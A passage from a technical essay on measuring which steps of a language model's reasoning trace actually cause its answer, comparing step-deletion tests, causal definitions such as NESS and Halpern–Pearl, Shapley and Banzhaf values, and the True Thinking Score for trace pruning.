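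The same problem can arise when many steps are deleted at once. In a 60-step trace, the first 30 steps might reach the answer one way and the last 30 another way, with every step of each derivation needed. The answer survives if either half alone is deleted. An experimenter who tested only one half might conclude that its 30 steps were irrelevant, when each half can substitute for the other.

Safely deleting k steps from a trace of T steps does prove two weaker claims. None of the deleted steps is critical, and, as Chowdhury and Manocha note, the smallest sufficient set has at most T − k steps. To prove that a step is substitutable, an experimenter needs to find one set of other steps that is safe to delete on its own but not together with that step. To prove that the step is irrelevant, the experimenter must rule out every such set.

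Nikankin and colleagues first remove sentences such as "So the answer is 889". Such a sentence is a sufficient set by itself, so no other step can be critical while it is in the trace. Next they keep only the shortest opening stretch of the trace that still yields the answer, partly to avoid analysing several redundant routes at once. If the worked example ran A, C, B, this cut would discard B before any deletion test. Then they look for a small sufficient set in two stages. They leave the steps deleted in the second stage unlabelled instead of calling them removable, which is right because some of those steps may be substitutes for ones that stayed.

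### INUS conditions and the NESS test

Philosophers and lawyers developed a similar scheme long before researchers began deleting steps from reasoning traces. Mackie's example was a short circuit that set a house on fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since something flammable had to be nearby, and the house could have caught fire in some other way. Mackie called it an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In the notation of the University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation*, A is an INUS condition of a result if the result occurs exactly when "AX or Y" holds, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For step A in the example with steps A, B and C, X is C, and Y is B and C together.

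The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. It counts a condition as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, traces both parts of this test to the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. Wright calls a condition that is necessary to such a set weakly necessary, whereas a but-for cause is strongly necessary. In a reasoning trace, critical steps are strongly necessary, while substitutable steps are only weakly necessary.

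According to Andreas and Günther, Mackie and Wright both require the sufficient set to be minimal. For monotone traces, this requirement doesn't change which steps count as causes, because if S is sufficient but S without s is not, every minimal sufficient set inside S contains s. The NESS causes are therefore the critical and substitutable steps. In a flat monotone trace, these are also the steps that the updated Halpern–Pearl definition counts as causes and the modified one counts as causes or parts of causes.

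Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright replies that Victoria also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that there is no obvious place to stop adding conditions, such as that she is not immune and that nobody gives her an antidote. A deletion experiment avoids this regress by running the model on the kept steps to test whether they are sufficient. But the example is also a case of preemption, which deletion still cannot distinguish from overdetermination.

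The NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions can identify different causes when steps influence one another. One reason is that NESS causation, as Beckers formalises it, is transitive, so a cause of a cause is also a cause. Suppose a model makes a mistake M, which prompts it to write a correction R. The answer Y is right if the correction is present or the mistake never happened, so R = M and Y = max(R, 1 − M). The mistake caused the correction and the correction caused the right answer, so M is a NESS cause of the right answer. M is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, because there is no contingency in which removing the mistake would make a right answer wrong.

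Beckers also gives an opposite case. Translated into reasoning steps, F is a formula that is useful only with a lemma L. The model never wrote L, so it took another route, G, which produced the answer. The equations are Y = max(min(F, L), G) and G = 1 − L. The updated definition makes F a cause because the answer would depend on F if L were present. F is not a NESS cause because the sufficient set in which F is necessary includes L, which the model never wrote. The modified definition agrees with NESS here because it does not allow L to be set to a value it did not have. This case does not arise in deletion experiments, since they never add a step.

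Caltais and colleagues identify another difference. In monotone models, every member of a minimal sufficient set of events that happened is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but they prove the converse only for certain structures, such as trees in which no two gates share an input. They draw two fault trees that fail under the same conditions. Both contain an event that never affects whether the system fails, but the event counts as a cause in only one of them. Something similar can happen in a trace. Suppose the answer requires A and either of two restatements, one that the model always writes after A and one that it writes regardless. If the experimenter deletes A or the second restatement and lets the model regenerate the first, the presence of the second never affects the answer. If the experimenter deletes the first restatement and keeps A, the answer depends on the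 second.

### Misleading steps

Everything so far has assumed monotonicity, which fails when a step can mislead. In the earlier trace with a mistake M and its correction R, for example, deleting R alone leaves 418 as the last value stated, and the reader answers 899. Deleting M as well leaves the 408 from A and restores the answer of 889.

The duality now fails. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {R, C}, whose minimal hitting sets are {C} and {A, R}. But the minimal breaking sets are {C} and {R}, because deleting R alone breaks the answer even though the sufficient set {A, C} does not contain it. The three classes also overlap, since R is critical by the deletion test but, like a substitutable step, is missing from one of the minimal sufficient sets. A set that hits every sufficient set still breaks the answer, but a breaking set no longer has to hit every sufficient set, so only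 one direction of the proof holds.

The problem can be fixed by requiring strong sufficiency, as Halpern's formal version of the NESS test does. A set is strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when any other events that actually happened are added. In a trace, this means that the answer survives whichever of the deleted steps the experimenter puts back. Strong sufficiency is monotone by definition. N∖D is strongly sufficient exactly when deleting any subset of D leaves the answer intact, so the minimal breaking sets do not change, and they are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal strongly sufficient sets. In the example, {A, C} is not strongly sufficient, because putting M back breaks the answer. That leaves {R, C}, whose minimal hitting sets, {R} and {C}, match the minimal breaking sets. A is now irrelevant, as it is under the updated and modified definitions.

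The repair takes a lot of computation, since checking strong sufficiency by brute force means testing every combination of the deleted steps. It is also unnecessary for an engineer compressing a trace, who will not put M back and can therefore use {A, C} as well as {R, C}.

Crediting R with the answer seems odd when R only undoes M. Halpern discusses a variant of the antidote story in which someone poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there, to make the bodyguard look good. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because without it the poison would have killed him. Halpern rejects this conclusion because poison without the antidote contradicts the story and is therefore abnormal. This argument is weaker for traces, because it is not unusual for a model to make a mistake and never correct it.

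A requirement other than correctness can also break monotonicity. Nikankin and colleagues require the kept steps to be attainable as well as sufficient, meaning that the model assigns the text a reasonably high probability after the question. This excludes a trace consisting only of "The answer is 889" on a hard problem. But adding an improbable sentence can lower the score, so a set of steps may pass while a larger set that contains it fails.

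### Merging and splitting steps

The classes also depend on where the experimenter divides the text. If A and B form a single step, deleting it removes both statements of 408, so the merged step is critical. In general, a merged step is critical exactly when the steps inside it contain a breaking set, and longer steps are more likely to contain one.

Merging can also change the class of a step that isn't merged. Suppose the experimenter merges A and C instead. The merged step is sufficient by itself, but B is useless without it, because removing the merged step also removes 481. B therefore changes from substitutable to irrelevant, although the text and the reader are the same.

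Chowdhury and Manocha divided traces into steps in three ways and ran the same search on each version. The search kept 49% of steps when a step was a sentence, 54% when it was a numbered item and 67% when it was a paragraph. This increase is expected, because a paragraph has to stay if any sentence in it is needed. A statement such as "half the steps are removable" therefore means little unless it comes with the rule used to split the trace.

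The Halpern–Pearl definitions are also sensitive to the choice of variables. In the Utrecht example, suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator does not. Caltais and colleagues show that under the original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut if the model has no separate variable for "nobody raised the alert". If that variable is added, the public's failure is no longer a cause, even though the lock still opens under the same conditions.

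### Search methods and what they miss

We measure the compute a search uses by counting its tests. One test means running the model on one shortened trace, which may take several completions.

| Method | Tests for T steps | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 2ᵀ (about a million for T = 20) | both lists of minimal sets | nothing |
| All pairs | T(T − 1)/2 (1,770 for T = 60) | redundancy sets with two members | larger redundancy sets |
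| Greedy backward deletion | at most T(T + 1)/2 (1,830 for T = 60) | one sufficient set | every other route, and perhaps a smaller set |
| Repeated greedy runs | the same for each run | several sufficient sets | routes that rarely survive |
| Hitting-set enumeration | up to T + 1 per minimal sufficient set, plus one per minimal breaking set | both lists of minimal sets | nothing, if the trace is monotone and the search finishes |

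Testing every pair of steps, after testing each step alone, finds the pair {A, B}. But if a trace states a result three times, deleting any two of the statements still gives a null result. Testing all triples in a 60-step trace takes another 34,220 tests.

Greedy backward deletion starts with the full trace and removes one step at a time for as long as the answer survives. This is the procedure that Chowdhury and Manocha use:

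```
keep = all steps
repeat:
    removable = each step s in keep for which
                keep without s still gives the answer
    if removable is empty:
        return keep
    delete from keep the removable step that does least harm
```

The harm of a deletion is how much it lowers the probability of the model's original answer. The first round takes T tests, the next T − 1, and so on, so the total is at most T(T + 1)/2. In a monotone trace, a single pass of T tests is enough, because a step that was needed earlier in the pass is still needed once fewer steps remain. Running more rounds also checks this assumption without extra tests, since a trace is not monotone if a step that could not be removed in one round can be removed in a later one.

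The procedure returns a set from which no single step can be deleted without changing the answer. In the worked example, this is {B, C} if the search deletes A first and {A, C} if it deletes B first, and neither run reveals the other route. The set need not be the smallest sufficient one either. If the trace also says "So the answer is 889" and the search deletes that sentence early, it ends with two steps when that sentence alone would have been enough. In a trace that is not monotone, the search can also stop too soon. Suppose one step adds 10 to the first product and another subtracts it again. Deleting only one of these steps changes the answer but deleting both does not, so the greedy search keeps both.

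Traces in Chowdhury and Manocha's experiments averaged about ten steps, which sets the limit at 55 tests. Even so, the full set of runs on three open models took a few days on a machine with eight A100 processors. Nikankin and colleagues count 87 steps in an average trace, which raises the limit to 3,828 tests. Chowdhury and Manocha also describe a method that needs fewer tests. It scores every step once by single-step deletion, then removes the lowest scorers first. Because it never recomputes the scores, B still appears safe to remove after A is gone.

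Repeating the greedy search in random order reveals some of the alternatives. In a monotone trace, a step that appears in some results but not in others is certainly substitutable. A step that never appears may be irrelevant, or it may have been deleted by chance in every run. If a trace states a needed result twenty times, each run keeps one of the statements at random, so a given statement has a 36% chance of never appearing in twenty runs. Random order also favours short routes. If one step is sufficient by itself and a separate route needs ten, the longer route survives only when the search tries to delete the single step before any of the ten, which happens in one run out of eleven.

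Hitting-set enumeration uses the duality to choose which steps to delete next. It keeps a list of the minimal sufficient sets found so far, computes a minimal hitting set H of that list, and deletes H from the full trace. If the answer survives, the remaining steps contain a minimal sufficient set that is not yet on the list, and one greedy pass finds it. If the answer does not survive, H is a minimal breaking set, because deleting any proper subset of H would leave at least one sufficient set on the list intact. The search ends when deleting any one of the list's minimal hitting sets breaks the answer.

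In the worked example, a first greedy pass might find the sufficient set {A, C}. One minimal hitting set of this list is {A}. Deleting A doesn't break the answer, and a greedy pass on the remaining steps adds {B, C} to the list. The minimal hitting sets are now {C} and {A, B}. Deleting either set breaks the answer, so the search is complete.

Computing a smallest hitting set is a hard problem, but it does not require running the language model, and according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), standard optimisation software handles it in practice. The number of sets is a bigger problem. If a trace states ten needed results twice each, there are ten redundancy sets but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets, one for each way of choosing a statement of every result. A complete enumeration has to find all 1,024, whereas testing every pair of the 20 steps finds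 the ten redundancy sets in 190 tests. Those ten pairs have no steps in common, so every sufficient set must contain at least ten steps.

All these methods assume that a test gives the same result every time, but a real model's answers often vary. If 1% of harmless deletions appear to break the answer by chance, testing 1,770 pairs will produce about 18 false redundancy sets. Greedy deletion can also discard a needed step because of one lucky correct answer, and it never puts steps back. Anyone who reports a redundancy set should therefore repeat the tests that define it. In a monotone trace, the only tests to repeat are the one with the whole set deleted and, for each member, the one with that member restored.

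### The complexity of deciding causation

We know how hard it is to decide whether something is a cause under each Halpern–Pearl definition. Eiter and Lukasiewicz determined this for the original definition, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) later did so for the updated one in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, and Halpern did so for the modified one.

| Definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
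|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete if every variable has two values, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | causes are always single events |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

For a problem in NP, a proposed solution is easy to check, but there may be no fast way to find one. Here the solution is a contingency that reveals the cause. Σ₂ᴾ is harder because even checking a contingency means considering all of the many subsets in the second clause of the updated definition. The D classes combine the question of whether some contingency works with the question of whether no smaller set would be enough. The modified definition is easier because it has no second clause.

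Monotonicity can also make a proposed cause easier to check. Caltais and colleagues prove that in fault trees this check takes polynomial time under the modified definition, although it remains NP-complete under the other two. For general models with two-valued variables, *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses software that solves logical formulas to do the check, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) proposes approximate algorithms for finding causes.

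These results concern models whose equations are written out. Nobody knows the equation that links a language model's answer to the steps in its trace, so an experimenter has to discover it one test at a time, which in the worst case can require a very large number of tests with any search method. Consider a trace with 20 interchangeable steps and one other step, s. Suppose the answer survives if at least 11 of the 20 remain and fails if 9 or fewer remain. With exactly 10 it also fails, except for one particular set of 10, which succeeds if s is present. This trace is monotone and s is substitutable, but the experimenter would find that s matters only by testing that one set out of the 184,756 possible sets of 10.

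## What single-step scores miss, and scores that count combinations

Few experimenters run enough tests to find redundancy sets. Most give each step a score from a single deletion, then add or average the scores to describe the whole trace. A real model's answers vary between runs, so let v(S) be the probability that the model gives its usual answer when the experimenter keeps only the steps in S. With N as the full set of steps, the single-step score of step i is

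dᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The effect of the whole trace is v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the no-trace baseline. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls dᵢ the counterfactual value. It is the simplest of the power indices, which game theorists devised to measure how much each player (here, each step) contributes to a joint result.

### When the scores add up to too little

Suppose that a step adds less when more of the other steps are already in the text. Formally, if S is a subset of T and step i is in neither, then

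v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T∪{i}) − v(T).

This property is called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Under it, the single-step scores can never add up to more than the effect of the whole trace. To prove this, start with no trace and add the steps one at a time, writing Sₖ for the first k steps. The gains form a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate term cancels:

v(N) − v(∅) = [v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)].

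The k-th bracket is the gain from adding step k to the steps before it. The score dₖ is the gain from adding the same step to all the others, which is a larger set. By diminishing returns, the bracket is at least dₖ, so

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ v(N) − v(∅).

The two sides are equal only if each step adds the same amount regardless of what else is in the text. Otherwise, the sum is smaller.

Conversely, single-step scores overcount steps that depend on each other. If the answer requires every step in a chain of n, each step scores 1 and the scores add up to n, although the whole trace has an effect of only 1.

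The worked example contains both kinds of relation. A and B are substitutes, but each needs C. In the shorter trace without B, A and C would each score 1, and their total of 2 would be too high. With B added, A and B each score 0 and C still scores 1. The sum now equals the true effect, but only because the two errors cancel. A and B still score 0 even though both are causes of the answer.

If a reader always responds the same way and fails without the trace, each step scores 0 or 1. The sum of the scores is then the number of critical steps, while the trace's true effect is 1. The sum is too low if there are no critical steps, correct if there is one, and too high if there are more. Zhai and colleagues found that the fraction of critical steps ranged from 0% to 8.9%. At 8.9%, a 32-step trace has about three critical steps, so the sum is about three times too high even though the other 29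 steps score zero.

For such a reader, returns diminish only if every minimal sufficient set is a single step, as when a trace only restates one result. Any trace that must supply two different results violates this condition, because the second result is worth more once the first is there. So single-step scores "systematically understate" a trace's effect if returns diminish, but not in general. A substitutable step always gets a score of zero from such a reader, whatever the single-step scores add up to.

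*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) may offer a real case of single-step scores understating a trace's effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Kimi-K2.5 was right 96% of the time with a trace and 2% without one. Yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. At that rate, a trace would need about 67 sentences for the scores to add up to the 94-point gain. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and conclude that the trace's structure helps but its content doesn't, though steps that can substitute for one another would produce the same numbers.

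The baseline in this case is suspicious, though. When the same model had to label film reviews as positive or negative without a trace, it scored 0% under each of three prompt formats. Basu and Chakraborty take the three formats as evidence that formatting was not the problem, but random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model was not giving usable answers. If so, some of the 94 points may have little to do with reasoning.

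A score can also miss a step's role when the model is allowed to rewrite the rest of the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a model evaluating a logical expression that is easy for it. The model reaches the right answer no matter where it resumes, so a step that works out part of the expression gets no credit, even though a different result at that step might have led to a wrong answer.

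### Deleting steps at random

A simple model shows how much single deletions can hide. Suppose an answer requires m results and the trace states each of them in r separate steps. An experimenter deletes each step independently with probability p. A result disappears only if all r of its steps do, which has probability pʳ, so the answer survives with probability

(1 − pʳ)ᵐ.

For three required results, this gives:

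| Steps per result | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Every single-step score in the second and third rows is zero. But with two steps per result, deleting half the steps at random loses the answer more than half the time. If the trace were never needed, every entry would be exactly 1, so random deletion can distinguish between the two explanations of a null result.

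The model also suggests a way to estimate how many copies of each result a trace contains. When p is small, the chance of losing the answer is about m·pʳ, so halving p divides the losses by about 2ʳ. With three results and two steps for each, losses fall from 3.0% at p = 0.1 to 0.75% at p = 0.05. Real traces are less regular. If a trace states some results once and others five times, most losses at low deletion rates come from the results stated once.

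### Degrees of responsibility

We can also score a step by how many other steps must be deleted before it becomes critical, instead of deleting steps at random. Chockler and Halpern use this kind of count to grade causes in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, but five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became critical. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the winner's voters is already critical and has degree 1.

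The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on the candidate cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

Step A becomes critical once B is removed, so A has degree 1/2, as does B. C has degree 1. In a flat monotone trace, a step's degree is 1/q, where q is the size of the smallest minimal breaking set that contains it. If a trace states a result twenty times, each statement has degree 1/20.

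Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to describe fault tolerance, which applies directly to pruning. If the highest degree of any step in a trace is 1/3, an engineer can delete any two steps without losing the answer.

However, the degree depends only on the size of the smallest contingency, not on how many others would work. In the random-deletion model with two steps per result, every step has degree 1/2 whether the answer requires three results or thirty. Deleting each step independently with probability 1/2 leaves the answer intact 42% of the time with three results and about 0.02% of the time with thirty.

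The degree also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, each throw has degree 1/2. If it also records which rock hit, Billy's degree falls to 0 and Suzy's rises to 1, provided the modeller allows a contingency in which Billy throws and misses. A deletion table is like the simpler model, so it gives A and B equal degrees even when one preempts the other.

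Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, for someone who is unsure of the facts. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considers possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an experimenter might think it equally likely that the reader can or cannot multiply. Step A's degree of responsibility is 0 if the reader can multiply and 1/2 if it cannot, so its degree of blame is 1/4. Measuring the no-trace baseline would remove the uncertainty.

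### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value averages a step's contribution over many contexts instead of looking for the easiest one. Imagine adding the steps to an empty page in random order and recording how much each one raises v when it arrives. A step's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S∪{i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of other steps. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

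In the worked example, C completes the answer in four of the six orders (ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA), A in one (CAB) and B in one (CBA). The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. They add up to the whole trace's effect because the gains in each order form the same telescoping sum as before.

The Banzhaf value weights every set of other steps equally, as if a coin toss decided whether to keep each one. A helps only if C is kept and B isn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so its value is 1/4. C helps unless both A and B are removed, so its value is 3/4.

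A lemma in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) can be used to check the Banzhaf values in the worked example. If the answer requires every step in a set T and nothing else, each step in T has Banzhaf value 2^(1−|T|). The example is the sum of the cases for {A, C} and {B, C}, minus the case for {A, B, C} to correct for double counting. A therefore gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

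| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

All three alternatives give A and B some credit, but neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value shows whether a step is safe to cut. Each step has a Shapley value of 1/n and a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−n) both in a chain of n necessary steps and in a trace that states one sufficient result n times. In the chain, a step helps only if all the others are present, and in the repetitive trace only if all the others are absent. Both indices weight those two contexts equally. By the duality between sufficient and breaking sets, the values also match whenever one trace's minimal sufficient sets are the other's minimal breaking sets. Single-step deletion distinguishes the chain from the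 repetitive trace, since every step scores 1 in the chain and 0 in the repetitive trace.

Naudot and colleagues also describe an index that depends only on how many steps are present. It measures the average gain when the number of steps increases from c − 1 to c. For a chain of three necessary steps, the gains are 0, 0 and 1, while for a result stated three times they are 1, 0 and 0. The worked example falls in between, with 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The index shows whether a trace is mostly a chain or mostly repetition, but gives no information about any particular step.

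Comparing Banzhaf values across traces can be misleading too. In a trace with three required results and two alternative steps for each, every step has a value of 9/32, or about 0.28. In a three-step chain, each step's value is only 0.25, even though every step is critical. This is because the calculation keeps or drops each of the other steps with equal probability, which usually breaks the chain whether or not the step being scored is present.

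Merging steps changes these values as well. If A and B become one step, that step and C are both necessary, so C's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The Owen value, a variant for players in known groups, keeps A and B separate but treats them as a group when dividing credit. It gives A and B 1/4 each and C 1/2. Naudot and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different groupings.

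### Interactions between pairs

A pairwise interaction index measures whether two steps substitute for each other or work together. With the steps in S already present, the interaction between i and j is

v(S∪{i, j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

The sign of the result shows whether two steps are substitutes (negative) or complements (positive), information that the Shapley and Banzhaf values lose. For A and B, the result is −1 if C is present and 0 if it is absent, so the average is −1/2. For A and C, it is +1 without B and 0 with B, so the average is +1/2.

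Without averaging, the score can miss interactions. It takes less compute to calculate the interaction only with all the other steps present, by deleting i and j separately and then together. This gives −1 for A and B, but 0 for A and C, because B can replace A. It also gives 0 for any two of three statements of the same result, since the third is still there.

Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, propose a score based on adding inputs in random order. If two inputs are redundant, only the first one added improves the prediction, and if they are synergistic, the improvement comes when the second is added. The score runs from −1 for perfect synergy to +1 for perfect redundancy, with the opposite sign convention from the index above. On synthetic data, it detected redundancy that SHAP interaction values,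 a popular index based on Shapley values, missed. This result may not carry over to reasoning steps, because one of the redundant inputs determined the target by itself. A fitted model could ignore the other input, leaving no interaction to find, whereas deleting steps in combination forces the model to use whatever is left.

### Applications to reasoning text

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to reasoning text, although the published methods avoid testing most combinations of steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which estimates how much each step raises the probability of the text that follows. It models the log probability of a later step as a sum of separate contributions from the earlier steps, and by default estimates those contributions by deleting one step at a time. Such a sum cannot represent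 steps that substitute for each other. If deleting A alone has no effect and deleting B alone has no effect, the model predicts that deleting both will also have no effect.

Wei and colleagues also tried a version that adds as many double deletions as single ones. They judged each version by how far the log probability fell when they removed the steps it ranked highest. On GSM8K, the extra deletions improved this measure by about 1% or less for all four models. This small gain is only weak evidence that redundancy is rare, because the double deletions were a random sample. With 60 steps, the method tests 60 of the 1,770 possible pairs, so it has about a 3% chance of testing any particular one. Even when it tests a pair, it models the effect as a sum of the steps' separate contributions. Wei and colleagues list the limits of linear equations as a weakness of their method and suggest Boolean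 functions as an alternative.

In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in the worked examples in a user's prompt, not in the model's own trace. They sample m sets of each size, which takes at most about 2mn² model runs for n expressions instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹. Nikankin and colleagues count 87 steps in an average trace, and ten samples per size could still take about 151,000 runs for a trace of that length. Xin and colleagues argue that the expressions in these examples are rarely redundant, which is plausible for a short example written to be clear but not for a long trace full of double-checking.

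Random variation in a model's outputs increases the computation needed. *llmSHAP* (2025), which analyses Shapley values for the inputs of language models, recommends running the model several times on each set of inputs to estimate the set's expected value. It suggests that reasoning steps could be analysed too, but studies only inputs.

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, measure redundancy without deleting steps. They convert steps and answers into numerical representations, then estimate how much of a step's information about the answer is already in earlier steps, how much is unique to it, and how much emerges only in combination. On a labelled benchmark, their index of repetition identified redundant steps with accuracy more than ten percentage points higher than the methods they compared it with.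 The index is useful for finding candidates such as B, but it describes the text and cannot show whether a model used a repeated step. Because it compares each step only with earlier ones, it flags the second statement of a result and not the first.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues designed their True Thinking Score to credit steps that single deletions miss. In a post about the method, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish steps that determine the answer together with the preceding text ("and") from steps that could replace that text ("or"), such as a check or an alternative solution.

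The score uses an intact context and a perturbed one, in which the experimenters alter the numbers in all the preceding steps. In each context, they compare the model's confidence in its original answer when the step is intact with its confidence when they have altered the step too. Let S₁(c) and S₀(c) be those two confidences, with c = 1 for the intact context and c = 0 for the perturbed one. The score is the average size of the two differences:

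TTS(s) = ½ ( |S₁(1) − S₀(1)| + |S₁(0) − S₀(0)| ).

Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one. Each step is a sentence, and each alteration adds a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to a number in the text. If the sentence under test contains no numbers, the experimenters delete it instead. They ask for the answer immediately after that sentence by adding "The final result is", so the model never sees the later steps.

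Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. They treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By this threshold, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B on the MATH benchmark were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME contest problems, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

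The second context seems to add information. Zhao and colleagues used high- and low-scoring steps to find a direction in a model's internal activations that makes the model follow or ignore a step. In two tests on MATH, directions based on scores from the intact context alone changed 10.0% and 41.6% of answers. Directions based on both contexts changed 38.0% and 62.5%.

The score also worked for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. After training on 300 traces pruned this way, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on MATH and used 488 tokens instead of 732. That is a reduction of one third, to about 67% of the original length, although Zhao and colleagues call it a 66% reduction. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and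 the average length fell from 349 tokens to 279.

### A check that scores zero

The worked example is a hard case for the True Thinking Score because B can replace A but not C. Suppose the trace runs C, A, B, and assume for simplicity that an altered step helps the reader no more than a missing one. In the intact context, C and A already give 889, so B makes no difference. In the perturbed context, C and A are both altered. B can still supply 408, but nothing supplies 481, so the reader fails with or without B. B therefore scores zero in both contexts. B matters only if A is gone and C remains, and the method never tests that combination.

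Under the same assumption, the score of a step in a monotone trace is half of what it adds to the steps before it, plus half of what it adds by itself. No single step is sufficient in the worked example, so the second half is always zero. All the credit goes to whichever step completes the answer:

| Written order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
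| C, B, A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

C scores zero in the last two rows even though it is critical, because the experimenter asks for the answer before 408 appears in the text. Averaging each step's score over all six orders gives exactly half its Shapley value, but a real trace has only one order.

An early calculation can be essential but have no effect on the answer until the rest of the working is there. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher and that most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations.

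But a real model might recalculate 481 from the question after the experimenters alter C, in which case B could earn a positive score. An altered step can also mislead the reader. If the reader uses the last value it finds and the experimenters change B's result to 410, the reader answers 891, and B scores 1/2 whether or not the reader needed the original B.

The pruning results suggest that scoring substitutable steps at zero does limited damage when engineers remove half of a trace. They do not show that every low-scoring step was decorative, because the remaining half may contain substitutes for the removed steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and may not capture every causal pathway.

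One remedy is to test each step in randomly chosen contexts, altering some of the other steps instead of all or none. How often a step makes a difference then depends on the deletion rate. Suppose an answer requires ten results and the trace states each one twice. A given step makes a difference only when its duplicate is deleted and at least one copy of each of the other nine results remains. This happens in about 4% of contexts if the experimenter deletes half of the other steps, but in about 14% if the experimenter deletes a fifth.

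## What is held fixed when a step is deleted

The deletion tables so far assumed that the rest of the trace stays fixed when a step is deleted. But later steps often exist because of earlier ones. If a model had never written that 17×24 = 408, it would not have written "so we add 408 to the second product". Keeping the later text fixed can therefore create a trace that the model would never have written, in which a result appears without the step that led to it. The experimenter can instead let the model write the rest of the trace again, but the model may then restore the deleted step. The two methods can give opposite results for the same step because they measure different effects.

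### Restatement, overdetermination and preemption

Suppose step A states that 17×24 = 408, and deleting it from frozen text leaves the answer of 889 unchanged. This can happen in three ways even though the result in A matters.

The first is restatement, where a later step copies the number from A, as in "So the first product is 408". Deleting A leaves the copy in the text, although the model would have had nothing to copy without A.

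In overdetermination, two steps derive the number independently. This is how the worked example treats A and the check B.

In preemption, one source supplies the number, and a backup would supply it only if that source were missing. One example is a reader that can multiply but does so only when there is no A to copy from.

The standard example of preemption is the case of Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have done the same. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to add variables for which rock hits. Let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH equal 1 if their rocks hit, and BS equal 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are:

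- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
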